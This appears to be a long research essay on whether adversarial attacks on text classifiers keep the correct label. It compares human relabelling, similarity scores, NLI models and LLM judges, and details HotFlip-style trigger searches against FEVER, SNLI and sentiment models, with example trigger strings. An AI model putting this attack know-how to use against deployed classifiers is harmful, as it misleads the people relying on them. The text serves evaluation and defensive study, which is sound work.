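The ranking of real attacks can change in the same way. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), 43 crowd workers tried to flip a classifier's predictions on film reviews by replacing single words without changing the sentiment. Four algorithms attacked the same 170 reviews, and other people then rated the sentiment of the altered reviews. The table gives percentages, and its last column is the product of the first two.

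| Attacker | Predictions flipped | Label kept, if flipped | Label kept, if not flipped | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SememePSO | 100 | 82 | – | 82 |
| TextFooler | 99 | 93 | 100 | 92 |
| Crowd workers | 49 | 58 | 90 | 28 |
| BAE | 43 | 82 | 97 | 35 |
| Genetic | 38 | 86 | 98 | 33 |

The crowd workers ranked third by flips but last by valid successes. Their texts were much less likely to have kept the correct label when the prediction flipped than when it didn't. We should expect this from a classifier with an accuracy of 94%, because its prediction will usually change when the sentiment does. Anyone checking a trigger should therefore sample from the texts that flipped, because a sample of all the texts with the trigger attached would make the flips look more valid than they are.

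### What each check measures

Each check can err in two directions, by missing a changed label or by rejecting a label that is still correct.

| Check | What it measures | Changed labels it may miss | Correct labels it may reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human relabelling | The label readers give the new text | Those where readers skip over the trigger | Those where odd wording confuses readers |
| STS score | Closeness in meaning to the original | Those changed by a negation or a single detail | Those of texts with additions that don't affect the answer |
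| NLI model | Whether one text follows from another | Those where the model relies on a misleading shortcut | Those of texts with harmless phrases that mislead it |
| Large language model | The label the model gives the new text | Those where it misreads the change | Those of texts with harmless negations |

### Asking people

In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) separate the requirement to keep the label from the requirement of similarity, and argue that only people can judge whether the label was kept. They point out that without this requirement, attacking a sentiment classifier would be trivial, because one could replace "amazing" with "awful".

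In the study *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, 378 people labelled short reviews as positive or negative, without knowing the original label or seeing two versions of the same text. Nine algorithms had altered some of the reviews by replacing words. Participants gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts, compared with 88.78% of the unaltered ones.

The second figure matters because readers sometimes disagree with a dataset even when nobody has changed the text. If they make such errors equally often on altered texts, and the attacks reversed a share $c$ of the labels, then

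$$0.8878\,(1-c) + 0.1122\,c = 0.7186$$

which gives a $c$ of about 22%. The paper's own figure of 28.14% for texts that people would put in a different class includes ordinary disagreement.

The rate for individual attacks ranged from 55.4% to 87.5%. Participants had to choose between "positive" and "negative", so the lowest rate, which is close to guessing, may partly reflect texts with no clear sentiment rather than reversed labels. For triggers such as "nobody", which readers could take in several ways, a study should also offer "cannot tell".

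The number of replaced words made no measurable difference to whether people gave the original label, so limiting that number may do little to preserve the label.

*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) had five crowd workers label each of 5,581 texts that had fooled a classifier, and found that 67.6% had kept their label. The rate was about 81% on three datasets of abusive comments but 48% to 52% on three sentiment datasets. In one example, an attack called IGA changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". IGA had the highest rate of keeping labels of any attack in the study of 378 people, so even a method that keeps labels relatively well can produce an obvious reversal.

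The scoring partly explains why the sentiment figures are low. Workers rated each text from 1 to 5, and Asthana and colleagues counted a positive or negative text as having lost its label if the median rating was exactly 3. They therefore counted texts that had become neutral as well as texts that had switched between positive and negative. The abuse figures are biased in the opposite direction because the team attacked only toxic comments, so if a worker rated everything toxic, every label would count as preserved.

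The wording of the question also matters. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, warn that people may call two sentences "similar" because they differ by only a few words. They instead asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack, both below their proposed minimum of 4. TextFooler, for example, changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

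But ratings of how well a text preserves meaning can't replace labels. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, three attacks had almost the same average rating, 2.07 to 2.09 out of 4, yet people gave the original label to 71%, 75% and 87% of the altered texts. The correct label can also change when the meaning doesn't. Morris and colleagues give the example of telling Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" can change the correct answer.

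A trigger leaves every original word in place, so it may preserve the label of a film review more often than these attacks do. But these studies cover sentiment and abuse, not NLI or fact checking, where one added detail can change the correct label.

Even if a universal trigger flips thousands of predictions, people need to relabel only a random sample of 100 flipped texts to estimate, to within about 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, how many still have their original correct label. A sample of 400 reduces the margin to about 5 points. These margins cover only sampling error, and relabelling more texts won't help if readers interpret the trigger in different ways.

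### Why similarity is a poor substitute

The STS scale runs from 0 for different topics to 5 for complete equivalence. A score of 4 means only unimportant details differ, and 3 means some important information differs or is missing. No score stands for contradiction. A sentence and its negation share a topic and nearly all their details, so they can score highly even though they cannot both be true. In the FEVER attack, claims with "nothing" in front averaged 4.29, which would mean the trigger changed only unimportant details.

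Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested whether recent embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, have this problem. Cao compared the vectors by cosine similarity. One test sentence was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", and people had rated "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost equivalent to it. Eight of nine models scored the negated sentence as more similar to the original than this paraphrase was, and the ninth scored them equally. The negated sentence's scores were between 0.93 and 0.97.

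Cao then repeated the comparison on a standard STS dataset. Each pair had a human similarity rating, and a program added a negated version of the first sentence. For pairs that people rated between 3 and 4, the models scored the negation as more similar to the first sentence than the second sentence was in 52% of cases. For pairs rated between 4 and 5, this still happened in about 23% of cases.

The problem can be worse in long texts, where one word makes up less of the whole. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of about 50 words on research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating one of the sentences gave 0.98.

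Not every similarity model fails in this way. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (Chiang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) compared 60 sentence encoders on six altered versions of each of 1,000 Reddit sentences. The changes included swapping in a synonym or an antonym, making a typing error and negating the sentence. Most encoders trained without labelled pairs barely reacted to negation, and some rated the negated sentence as closer to the original than the synonym version was.

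Further training on NLI data greatly lowered the similarity of negated pairs, probably because NLI examples teach a model to separate contradictory sentences. Encoders trained only on questions and answers remained insensitive to negation, which makes sense because a sentence and its negation can both be plausible answers to the same question. Encoders trained on a mixture of 1.17 billion pairs were also insensitive, because only 0.24% of them were NLI pairs.

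The usual STS benchmarks do not reveal these differences. Chiang and colleagues found two encoders with average benchmark scores of 81.07 and 81.12, but only the first rated negated sentences as very similar to the originals. Sentence pairs in those benchmarks share relatively few words, whereas a text with a trigger contains every word of the original. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge whether a trigger has changed the correct label.

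Retraining can make a model more sensitive to negation. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, trained an encoder on tens of thousands of pairs, with negated sentences as examples of low similarity. On a test set of translation errors, its sensitivity to negation rose from 0.14 to 0.65, on a scale where an unrelated sentence scores about 1. But a model that penalises every negation might also reject "and false is not true", which leaves the label intact, and it might not detect that "sad" adds a claim the caption doesn't support.

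One could also require the altered text to be very similar to the original. Morris and colleagues looked for thresholds at which people would agree that an attack preserved the meaning, and settled on a cosine similarity of 0.98 for whole sentences and 0.9 for each pair of swapped words. With these thresholds and a grammar check, TextFooler's success rate on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The thresholds also reject texts whose meaning changed but whose label did not, so the drop doesn't measure how many of the original successes were invalid.

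The word threshold limited the attack more than the sentence threshold did. Success rose to between 53% and 87% without the word threshold, compared with 23% to 45% without the sentence threshold. A trigger replaces no word, so an attacker who adopted these rules would be limited only by the weaker sentence threshold. The negated sentence about grants would just meet a cutoff of 0.98, although its score came from a different encoder.

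The similarity score needed to keep the correct label can also differ between datasets. *LBA* (2026) compared several word-replacement attacks on BERT and had GPT-4o label the results. On film-review sentences, the paper's own method produced texts with an average similarity of 0.85, but GPT-4o gave only 66% of them the original label. On Yelp reviews, an older method's texts averaged only 0.69, yet 93% got the original label. The Yelp reviews averaged 152 words and the film-review sentences 20, so a Yelp review probably had more unchanged text that showed the writer's opinion. A cutoff of 0.8 would reject most of the valid Yelp texts and accept many invalid film-review sentences.

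### Using an NLI model

An NLI model can detect contradictions, which a similarity score cannot represent. One could test whether the claim with the trigger attached entails the original claim, whether the original entails it, or both.

Neither the one-way nor the two-way test reliably shows whether the label survived. If the trigger adds a clause, the new claim always entails the old one. "There are animals outdoors and they are asleep" entails "There are animals outdoors", but it is false of a photo of running dogs. A one-way test would accept this trigger even though it changes the label. A two-way test would reject it, but would also reject the same clause added to a hypothesis that already contradicted the caption, even though the label stays the same.

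A more direct check is to have a second NLI model label the new claim against the evidence. However, the second model may have learned the same shortcuts as the first. Triggers for SNLI worked on a model that the attackers had not used in their search, so two such models may agree only because the same word misleads both.

*Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) had language models edit texts to change the correct label, then compared 15 models with 90 people as judges of whether the label had changed. In all ten groups of SNLI pairs, people found that every sampled edit had changed the label. BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SNLI detected a change in only 61% to 71% of the pairs. The real gap may be smaller, because the human result is suspiciously uniform for annotators who agreed only moderately. Still, a judge that misses label changes would make a trigger look more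 label-preserving than it is.

### Using a large language model

A large language model can label a new text from a description of the task, without training on the dataset. This may be an advantage, because Wang and colleagues found that the best judges were usually models that had not been fine-tuned on the dataset and were unrelated to the model that had edited the texts. The judges that were most accurate on ordinary examples were often poor at detecting changed labels.

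Even the best judge's estimate of the share of labels that had changed differed from the human figure by an average of 22.78 percentage points. On SNLI, all the judges' estimates were lower than the human figure, but on film reviews they were mostly higher. In one group of film reviews, people judged that 42% of the edits had changed the label, while Llama 3 70B's estimate was 86%. An evaluator therefore can't correct a judge's estimates on one task by subtracting the bias measured on another.

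The results in *LBA* look better. GPT-4o gave the original label to between 61% and 66% of the altered film-review sentences, depending on the attack, and ten volunteers did so for 63% to 70%. But the volunteers labelled texts from attacks that were allowed more queries to the classifier, so they and GPT-4o did not label the same texts. They could also disagree about individual texts even though their averages are similar.

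Triggers that leave the correct label unchanged can mislead a language model as well. Phrases such as "and false is not true" misled GPT-4 on NLI so often that a GPT-4 judge would have reported many label changes that never happened.

Attackers sometimes use such judges as evidence that their examples are valid. *S1-Evo* (2026) describes an attack that adds misleading evidence to the input of a decision model. GPT-5 and two other language models checked 400 successful examples and judged that the correct answer was unchanged in 96.75% of them. These models are much newer than GPT-4 and were asked specifically whether the added text changed the answer, but their agreement with one another doesn't establish that people would agree with them. In a related task, deciding whether a model's output is harmful, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that language-model judges did only slightly better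 than chance against human labels when the outputs came from adversarial attacks.

A small human sample can correct for a judge's errors. Let $r$ be the share of intact labels that the judge recognises as intact, and $s$ the share of changed labels that it recognises as changed. If the judge reports that a share $q$ of all labels survived, the true share $k$ satisfies

$$q = kr + (1-k)(1-s), \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{q+s-1}{r+s-1}$$

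With $r = 0.9$, $s = 0.7$ and $q = 0.6$, the true share is 50%. The human sample should come from the same dataset and trigger, since Wang and colleagues found that judges' errors vary across datasets. If a judge does no better than chance, $r+s$ equals 1 and the denominator is zero, so no correction can recover the true share.

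## How does a search that must keep the label work, and what does it cost?

A researcher can check the labels after a search has finished or build a check into the search itself. In their attack on FEVER, Atanasova and colleagues built one into the search by adding a term to the objective that favours triggers that keep a claim close to its original meaning. The attack then lost about 60% of its strength, measured against the original labels. Some of the lost strength may have come from changing the correct label rather than fooling the classifier, since the words that dropped out included several that can change it.

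### Two scores for every word

The search uses two models. One is the fact-checking classifier under attack, whose loss on the target label is $L$. The other is the RoBERTa model that scores the similarity (STS) of the claim with and without the trigger. Its loss $L'$ is lowest at a score of 5. HotFlip can estimate the effect of a swap on either loss, so the attacker computes both estimates and adds them:

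$$\arg\min_{b \in V} \Big( (e_b - e_a)^{\top} \nabla_{e_a} L \;+\; (o_b - o_a)^{\top} \nabla_{o_a} L' \Big)$$

Here $a$ is the current trigger token, $b$ is a candidate from the vocabulary $V$, and $e$ and $o$ are the embeddings in the fact-checking model and the similarity model. The embeddings can differ in length because each product is a single number. The models must share a vocabulary so that every candidate has two scores, and two versions of RoBERTa share one.

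Atanasova and colleagues scaled both losses to between 0 and 1, then gave the fact-checking loss a weight of 0.6 and the similarity loss a weight of 0.4. When they tried equal weights, the search tended to keep its starting token. A likely reason is that no replacement scored better than the current token, which always scores zero in the equation because both differences are zero. This would happen if every word that helped the attack worsened the similarity term by more than it improved the fact-checking term.

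The search without the similarity term (the plain search, from here on) started from the word "a", while the joint search started from RoBERTa's mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. Atanasova and colleagues explain that the similarity term picks candidates close to the initial token, so starting from an ordinary word would have kept the search among that word's neighbours.

In the earlier toy case, the plain search chose candidate A. Suppose A, B and C also have the similarity scores in the table below. A positive score means that the word moves the claim away from its original meaning.

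| Candidate | Attack score | Similarity score | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.3 | 1.5 | −0.78 + 0.60 = −0.18 |
| B | −1.0 | 0.1 | −0.60 + 0.04 = −0.56 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22 |

B now scores higher than A because it hardly affects the meaning, though it is slightly weaker as an attack. C preserves the meaning best, but it would make the attack weaker than the current word does. A would rank first again only if the attack score had a weight above about 0.82.

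The second model increases the search time from about 29 minutes per run with the plain objective to 169 minutes with the joint one. Atanasova and colleagues ran both searches for three passes over the data and kept the ten best triggers for each direction.

### Similarity or entailment?

The paper describes the second term inconsistently. The abstract calls it the entailment loss of an NLI model, and the introduction calls it an NLI model's loss on the class under attack. The method section and results use the STS loss instead, so the reported figures appear to come from the STS version. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (Atanasova, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the paper as a chapter, keeps the introduction's wording next to the STS equation.

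An NLI loss and a similarity loss would favour different triggers. With the loss described in the introduction, a trigger would score well if a second model still gave the new claim its original label. An NLI loss could therefore allow an addition that leaves a refuted claim refuted, while a similarity loss would penalise it.

An NLI loss has its own weakness, though, because it pushes the second model towards the original label while the first term pushes the classifier towards a different one. If both models have learned the same shortcuts, a word that lowers one loss will usually raise the other, and the search will find few triggers. It can succeed only with words on which the models disagree, and the second model is sometimes wrong about those.

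### A penalty is not a limit

The joint search is meant to keep the label, but it can still change it, because the objective only penalizes low similarity. With weights of 0.6 on the fact-checking loss and 0.4 on the similarity loss, a candidate scores better than the current token if the similarity loss rises by less than 1.5 times the fall in the fact-checking loss. The search can therefore choose a word that changes the meaning a lot if it is extremely effective against the classifier.

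Morris and colleagues instead made a strict version of TextFooler that rejected any change below a fixed similarity threshold, however well it worked. People's average agreement that the meaning was intact rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18 on a five-point scale, depending on the dataset, but the attack rarely succeeded.

When a search uses a penalty, its result depends on the penalty's weight. *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (2024) tested an attack on whole sentences with five similarity weights from 0 to 2. As the weight rose, similarity increased and the success rate fell. Atanasova and colleagues report detailed results for only one pair of weights, so their figures give two points on a curve of success rate against similarity. They don't show whether a slightly larger weight on similarity would have removed the most suspicious triggers.

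The penalty also applies to an average over many claims, so a trigger could reverse a few claims and still have a high average similarity if it barely affects the rest. An attack on a single text doesn't have this problem, but an automatic similarity score can still be misleading.

In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) attacked each text separately by replacing or deleting words. Their search collected several versions that fooled the classifier and kept the one with the highest similarity score. On FEVER claims, it fooled a RoBERTa classifier essentially every time, with an average similarity of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. Human judges compared a sample of the altered claims with the originals and found that 7% preserved the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense.

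According to CheckThat! Lab's *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*, at least two annotators judged each pair, and a third joined them if they disagreed. But they judged meaning, so some of the 63% may have kept their label. Replacing a word is also more likely to change the meaning than putting one in front of an intact claim. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a high average similarity as evidence that a search has preserved the meaning, let alone the label.

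### What the similarity term cost on FEVER

Atanasova and colleagues measured both searches by the classifier's F1 on the class under attack, using the original labels. A higher F1 means the classifier still gives more claims their original label, so the attack is weaker. The table gives averages over ten triggers per direction. Without a trigger, F1 was .938 on supported claims, .846 on refuted claims and .817 on NEI claims.

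| Direction | F1, plain search | F1, joint search | STS, plain search | STS, joint search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported → refuted | .060 | .702 | 4.27 | 4.63 |
| Supported → NEI | .611 | .717 | 4.50 | 4.72 |
| Refuted → supported | .749 | .778 | 4.74 | 4.81 |
| Refuted → NEI | .715 | .779 | 4.80 | 4.86 |
| NEI → refuted | .685 | .780 | 4.38 | 4.89 |
| NEI → supported | .793 | .821 | 4.83 | 4.80 |
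| Overall | .602 | .763 | 4.59 | 4.79 |

Overall, the plain triggers lowered F1 by .264 and the joint triggers by .103. The joint search improved similarity slightly in five of the six directions. Claims without a trigger averaged 5.14, so it recovered only about a third of the similarity lost with the plain triggers. In the direction from NEI to supported, the joint triggers gave lower similarity on average than the plain ones, and F1 was slightly higher than without a trigger.

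Two thirds of the overall change comes from one direction, supported to refuted, where F1 rose by .642. In the other five directions, it rose by between .028 and .106. The average over all six is therefore a poor guide to how much the similarity term usually weakens the triggers. In most directions, the plain triggers were not very strong to begin with.

The joint triggers did not make the claims more fluent than the plain ones did. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, averaged 12.97 with the joint triggers and 12.96 with the plain ones, compared with 11.92 without a trigger. The joint search still adds an unconnected word to a finished sentence.

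Later descriptions of this work can mix up the two sets of results. Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, write that the attack keeps claims grammatical and coherent and is particularly effective at changing predictions from supported to refuted. But the large drop in that direction, to an F1 of .060, came from the plain triggers, which Atanasova and colleagues themselves suspect of reversing the claims' meaning. With the similarity term, the average attack from supported to refuted was hardly stronger than the one from supported to NEI. The coherent claims came from a separate step, in which a language model wrote new claims around the triggers.

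### Which triggers remained

Individual triggers can differ widely from these averages. From supported to refuted, the standard deviation of F1 was .237 for the joint triggers and .034 for the plain ones. The table lists the three strongest triggers from the joint search in each direction, with F1 and similarity in brackets.

| Direction | Strongest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported → refuted | never (.048, 4.27) | every (.637, 4.61) | didn (.719, 4.99) |
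| Supported → NEI | always (.299, 4.77) | every (.637, 4.61) | investors (.696, 4.92) |
| Refuted → supported | over (.761, 4.74) | about (.765, 4.83) | her (.774, 4.51) |
| Refuted → NEI | top (.757, 4.76) | also (.770, 5.03) | when (.776, 4.84) |
| NEI → refuted | only (.562, 4.68) | there (.764, 4.85) | just (.786, 4.92) |
| NEI → supported | of (.802, 4.92) | is (.815, 4.93) | A (.818, 4.90) |

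"Never" is almost as strong as the best plain triggers and accounts for most of the spread in its direction. If it is one of ten triggers with an average F1 of .702, the other nine average about .775.

F1 can be turned into a rough share of claims, which is easier to interpret. Let $r$ be the share of supported claims that the classifier labels "supported", and let $q$ be the number of other claims that it wrongly labels "supported", divided by the number of supported claims. Then

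$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + q}$$

The attacker adds the trigger only to supported claims, so $q$ should stay the same. Writing $F_1^{0}$ and $r_0$ for the values without a trigger, and solving for $r$ before and after the attack, gives

$$\frac{r}{r_0} = \frac{F_1\,(2 - F_1^{0})}{F_1^{0}\,(2 - F_1)}$$

By this estimate, correct predictions on supported claims fall to 3% of their original number with "never", 20% with "always", 53% with "every" and 64% with "didn".

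The similarity model gave "never" a score of 4.27, the lowest of the 18 triggers in the table and slightly lower than the score of "nothing" in the plain search. The score reflected a change in meaning, but the search still selected "never" because the gain in attack strength outweighed the low score. A minimum similarity score of 4.7 would have worked better here, since it would have excluded "never", "every" and "only".

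"Didn" may be a different kind of failure. It is the first piece of "didn't" after RoBERTa's tokeniser splits the word. The similarity model scored it 4.99, or almost no change. One reader might take it for a typing error, in which case the classifier's changed answers are mistakes. Another might complete the word and see a denial, and no similarity threshold would settle which reading is right.

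This may be why the paper gives two different counts of negation words. The results section reports one among the 18 triggers, down from eight in the plain search, while the appendix reports two. "Never" must be one of the two, and the other is most likely "didn".

Counting negation words also misses other ways to change a label. "Always" turns a claim that something happened into a claim that it always happens, which the evidence may not establish. The correct label could then be "not enough info" (NEI), the same label targeted by the search that found "always". Its similarity of 4.77 would pass a minimum of 4.7. "Every" can also make a claim more general, although it has no clear meaning in front of a name, as in "every The Rodney King riots". "Only" was already among the plain triggers and is still the strongest one from NEI to refuted.

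The strongest triggers that remain for supported claims are still words that could change the correct answer. Words such as "investors", "there" and "also" are much less likely to do so. Adding "investors" eliminated about 40% of the classifier's correct predictions on supported claims. Its effect was much smaller than that of "never", but it is probably better evidence of a weakness in the classifier.

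### Part of the loss may come from the search

An attacker needs only one good trigger. The F1 under the strongest trigger in each direction averages .445 for the plain search and .538 for the joint search. By this measure, the similarity term weakened the attack by .093, compared with .161 for the average over ten triggers. However, much of the remaining strength comes from "never" and "always", so a stricter search would have lost more.

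The joint search also seems to have missed some good triggers. From refuted to NEI, the plain search had found "recommended", with an F1 of .658 and a similarity of 4.94. It was a stronger attack than any of the joint search's triggers in that direction and had a higher similarity than "top" and "when", so a search for both qualities should have ranked it above those two. From NEI to supported, the plain trigger "existed" was at least as good on both measures as the three that replaced it, though the margins were tiny.

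The plain search missed some triggers too. For attacks from NEI to refuted, its best trigger was "Only", with an F1 of .624, while the joint search found "only", with a lower F1 of .562 and a marginally higher similarity. If both searches had been perfect, adding a penalty could not have produced a better attack. F1 is only a stand-in for the loss that the searches minimise, which may explain small reversals like this one, but the gap for "recommended" is larger.

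Morris and colleagues warn against changing the search and the constraint at the same time, because it is then unclear which change caused a difference in success. When they gave TextFooler and an earlier genetic attack the same constraints, the genetic search did slightly better, with 95.0% against 91.1% under loose constraints and 12.0% against 10.6% under strict ones, although TextFooler had previously seemed better. Atanasova and colleagues changed the starting token along with the objective, so some of the lost strength may be due to the new start. A plain search from the mask token would have separated the two effects.

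### How much of the lost strength was real?

The measured loss includes any successes that were never valid because the correct label had changed, and losing those costs nothing.

Thorne, Vlachos and two co-authors had already proposed a correction for attacks on FEVER a year earlier. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, define the potency of an attack as its average damage multiplied by the share of its examples that are correct:

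$$\text{Potency}(a) = c_a \cdot \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \big(1 - f_s\big)$$

where $S$ is the set of systems tested, $f_s$ is the score of system $s$ on the attack's examples, from 0 to 1, and $c_a$ is the share of correct examples. To estimate $c_a$, they labelled about 100 examples from each attack without seeing the intended labels. An example counted as correct if it was grammatical, had the right label and met the requirements of the task.

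Multiplying damage by the share of correct examples reversed the ranking. An attack that automatically paraphrased claims did the most damage, 65.64%, but only 34% of its examples were correct, so its potency was 22.32%. Hand-written rules did 63.16% damage with 89.5% of examples correct, for a potency of 56.53%. Even unmodified FEVER claims had a higher potency than the paraphrases, at 43.46%.

Atanasova and colleagues have no such share for their triggers. The full definition would be of little use for them anyway, because almost any claim with an unconnected word in front is ungrammatical, so both searches would score close to zero. Here it matters only whether the correct label stayed the same. Potency also applies one rate to all examples, including those whose predictions did not flip.

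By the conversion above, the average plain trigger flipped about 96% of the correct predictions on supported claims to refuted, and the average joint trigger flipped about 35%. That is a loss of about 61 flips per 100 correctly classified claims. The effect of this loss on the number of valid successes depends heavily on the missing figure, so the table shows it under four invented assumptions about the labels.

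| Label changed, plain flips | Label changed, joint flips | Valid successes, plain | Valid successes, joint | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 96 | 35 | 61 |
| 50% | 20% | 48 | 28 | 20 |
| 80% | 20% | 19 | 28 | −9 |
| 100% | 20% | 0 | 28 | −28 |

In the last two rows, the joint search exposes more faults than the plain one, even though its measured attack is much weaker. The two searches would expose the same number of faults if about 64% of the plain search's flips involved a changed label and none of the joint search's did. The published F1 scores are compatible with all four rows.

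The first row is unlikely because the strongest plain triggers from supported to refuted were "only", "nothing" and "nobody", and careful readers are very unlikely to ignore these words in every claim. The last row is unlikely too, since some readers would surely ignore "nothing" as a stray word. The truth is probably in between, and a large part of the .642 loss was probably not real.

Most triggers should not change the correct label of a refuted claim, so the loss on these claims is more likely to be genuine. But F1 on refuted claims rose by only .029 and .064 in the two directions, together about a tenth of the total rise over all six directions. The rest came from supported and NEI claims.

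The similarity scores can't narrow the range much further, because each is an average for a trigger, and whether the label changes depends on the individual claim. They also don't rank the suspicious words consistently, since "always" scores higher than the harmless-looking "her". F1 doesn't narrow the range either, because it doesn't show which wrong label the classifier chose.

Human labels are missing for the claims with triggers attached, but *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) reports labels of this kind for other altered claims. An annotator labelled 690 altered claims from FEVER and the related dataset FEVEROUS, 30 for each of 23 persuasion techniques, as true, false or lacking enough information. The study dropped every technique that kept the original label in 80% of cases or fewer. The remaining 15 kept it in 90.22% of cases.

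That rule constrains the label directly, which no similarity score does. Applied to triggers, it would probably remove "never" however strong its attack, and would judge "didn" by how people read it. Thirty claims per trigger would be enough to identify the clear cases but not the close ones, because an observed rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

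## Can restricting the trigger's words or form keep the label?

The similarity penalty failed to exclude "never" because the word's strength as an attack outweighed its low similarity score. A rule that limits which strings the search may consider avoids this trade-off because it excludes any string that breaks it, however effective. Researchers have tried banning opinion words, requiring natural-sounding phrases, and banning words that name the subject of the question. The last rule works well when the question is about a text's topic, but none of the three would protect the labels in NLI.

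### Lists of forbidden words

Wallace and colleagues took their forbidden words from an opinion lexicon that Minqing Hu and Bing Liu first published in 2004. According to socius-org, Hu and Liu started from 30 adjectives and repeatedly looked up synonyms and antonyms in WordNet, a database of English words. They tested the result on Amazon reviews of five electronics products, including two digital cameras and a mobile phone. The lexicon contains 6,786 words, according to Quantargo's *Sentiment lexicon from Bing Liu and collaborators*.

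The list has gaps. *Opinion Lexicon* (mkulakowski2, 2012), a copy of the list's negative half, contains "drowning", "collapse" and "emptiness" but not "drown", "collapses" or "empty". It also lacks "soggy" and "flat", which a film critic could use as complaints. Song and colleagues banned the words in the same lexicon when they attacked film reviews. Their rerun of the 2019 search found "drown soggy timeout", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89% to 19%.

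If Li and colleagues used this list, such gaps may also explain why some words got past their ban in the attack on Yelp reviews. The list lacks "inedible", which people don't use to describe cameras, and it includes "horrible" but not the capitalised "Horrible".

The list also bans words that express no opinion of a film, such as "plot" and "fiction". It even includes "funny" as a negative word, though Arockiaraj and colleagues found it among the three most frequent words in positive film reviews after removing common words. Banning too many words doesn't make the correct label more likely to change, but it rules out triggers that might have exposed real mistakes by the classifier.

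A ban also has to work in practice, and the one that Singla and colleagues describe probably failed. Their search still returned "useless endurance useless", although a list that contains "pointless" and "meaningless" would almost certainly include "useless". One of their triggers for negative reviews ended in "enjoyable". They knew about the problem, because they left film reviews out of another experiment after deciding that the words they would have added were "bound to change sentiment scores", an objection that also applies to "useless".

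The attack was almost as strong without the word "enjoyable". The trigger "compassionately hickenlooper gaghan" cut accuracy on negative reviews from 80.3% to 8.1%, compared with 7.9% for the trigger containing "enjoyable". "Compassionately" is faintly positive, but few readers would take two surnames as praise for a film, so most of the changed predictions are probably classifier errors.

The table compares three-word triggers for positive film reviews, with accuracy in per cent.

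| Source | Rule | Trigger | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Natural phrase, no opinion words | "but neither the" | 89.0 | 43.0 |
| Wallace and colleagues | No opinion words | "zoning tapping fiennes" | 86.2 | 29.1 |
| Song and colleagues, rerun of the 2019 search | No opinion words | "drown soggy timeout" | 89.0 | 18.9 |
| Singla and colleagues | No opinion words, but the ban leaked | "useless endurance useless" | 93.6 | 9.6 |
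| Arockiaraj and colleagues, rerun of the 2019 search | None | "sucks lifeless lifeless" | 91.0 | 8.6 |
| Arockiaraj and colleagues | Natural phrase | "irredeemably disgusting garbage" | 91.0 | as low as 4 |

The more openly a trigger condemns the film, the lower the classifier's accuracy. The teams trained their classifiers separately, so small differences in accuracy mean little. But we would expect this pattern if part of the triggers' measured strength came from words that really make the review more negative.

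### "Irredeemably disgusting garbage"

Arockiaraj and colleagues wanted triggers that read like ordinary phrases. They took 100 candidate words for each position from the 2019 search and kept those that fitted a common pattern, such as adverb, adjective, noun. They then ranked the combinations by

$$L - 0.00005 \times \text{perplexity}$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss on the correct label and the perplexity comes from GPT-2, a language model from 2019. An increase of 20,000 in perplexity therefore cancels one unit of loss. They report no ban on opinion words. All three words of "irredeemably disgusting garbage" are in the negative lexicon, so the ban of Wallace and colleagues would have excluded it.

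The required form didn't protect the label and may have made things worse. An adverb, an adjective and a noun in a row can express a verdict on a film, and many words common in film reviews fit that pattern. The triggers for negative reviews included "fearlessly captivating vulnerability" and "wondrously radiant vitality". Accuracy fell to as little as 4% on positive reviews and 12% on negative ones, compared with 9% on both for the search without the rule. Restricting a perfect search cannot improve its result, so the stronger attack on positive reviews probably came from the beam search added at the same time. Even so, the rule weakened the attack very little.

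Putting the trigger in front of a review can make the correct label unclear. One review in the test calls its film "as surreal as a dream and as detailed as a photograph". With the trigger added, the text calls something garbage and then praises the film's images. A reader might suspect sarcasm, a quotation from somebody who hated the film, or two reviews run together. "Mixed" or "cannot tell" seems the fairest label, but neither is one of the classifier's two labels.

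Whether a trigger keeps the label also depends on the review. SST scores run from 0 to 1, with positive above 0.6, negative at 0.4 or below, and neutral in between. Suppose the trigger on its own would score 0.05 and a reader gives it a quarter of the weight. A rave with a score of 0.82 then drops to 0.63 and stays positive, while a mildly favourable review drops from 0.65 to 0.50 and becomes neutral. If the reader gives the trigger half the weight, the rave drops to 0.44, which is neutral, and the mild review to 0.35, which is negative. The weights are invented, but they show how one trigger can preserve some labels, change others to neutral and reverse a few. The rave never becomes negative in this example, so a classifier that labels nearly every review negative is probably still making mistakes, though nobody has measured how many.

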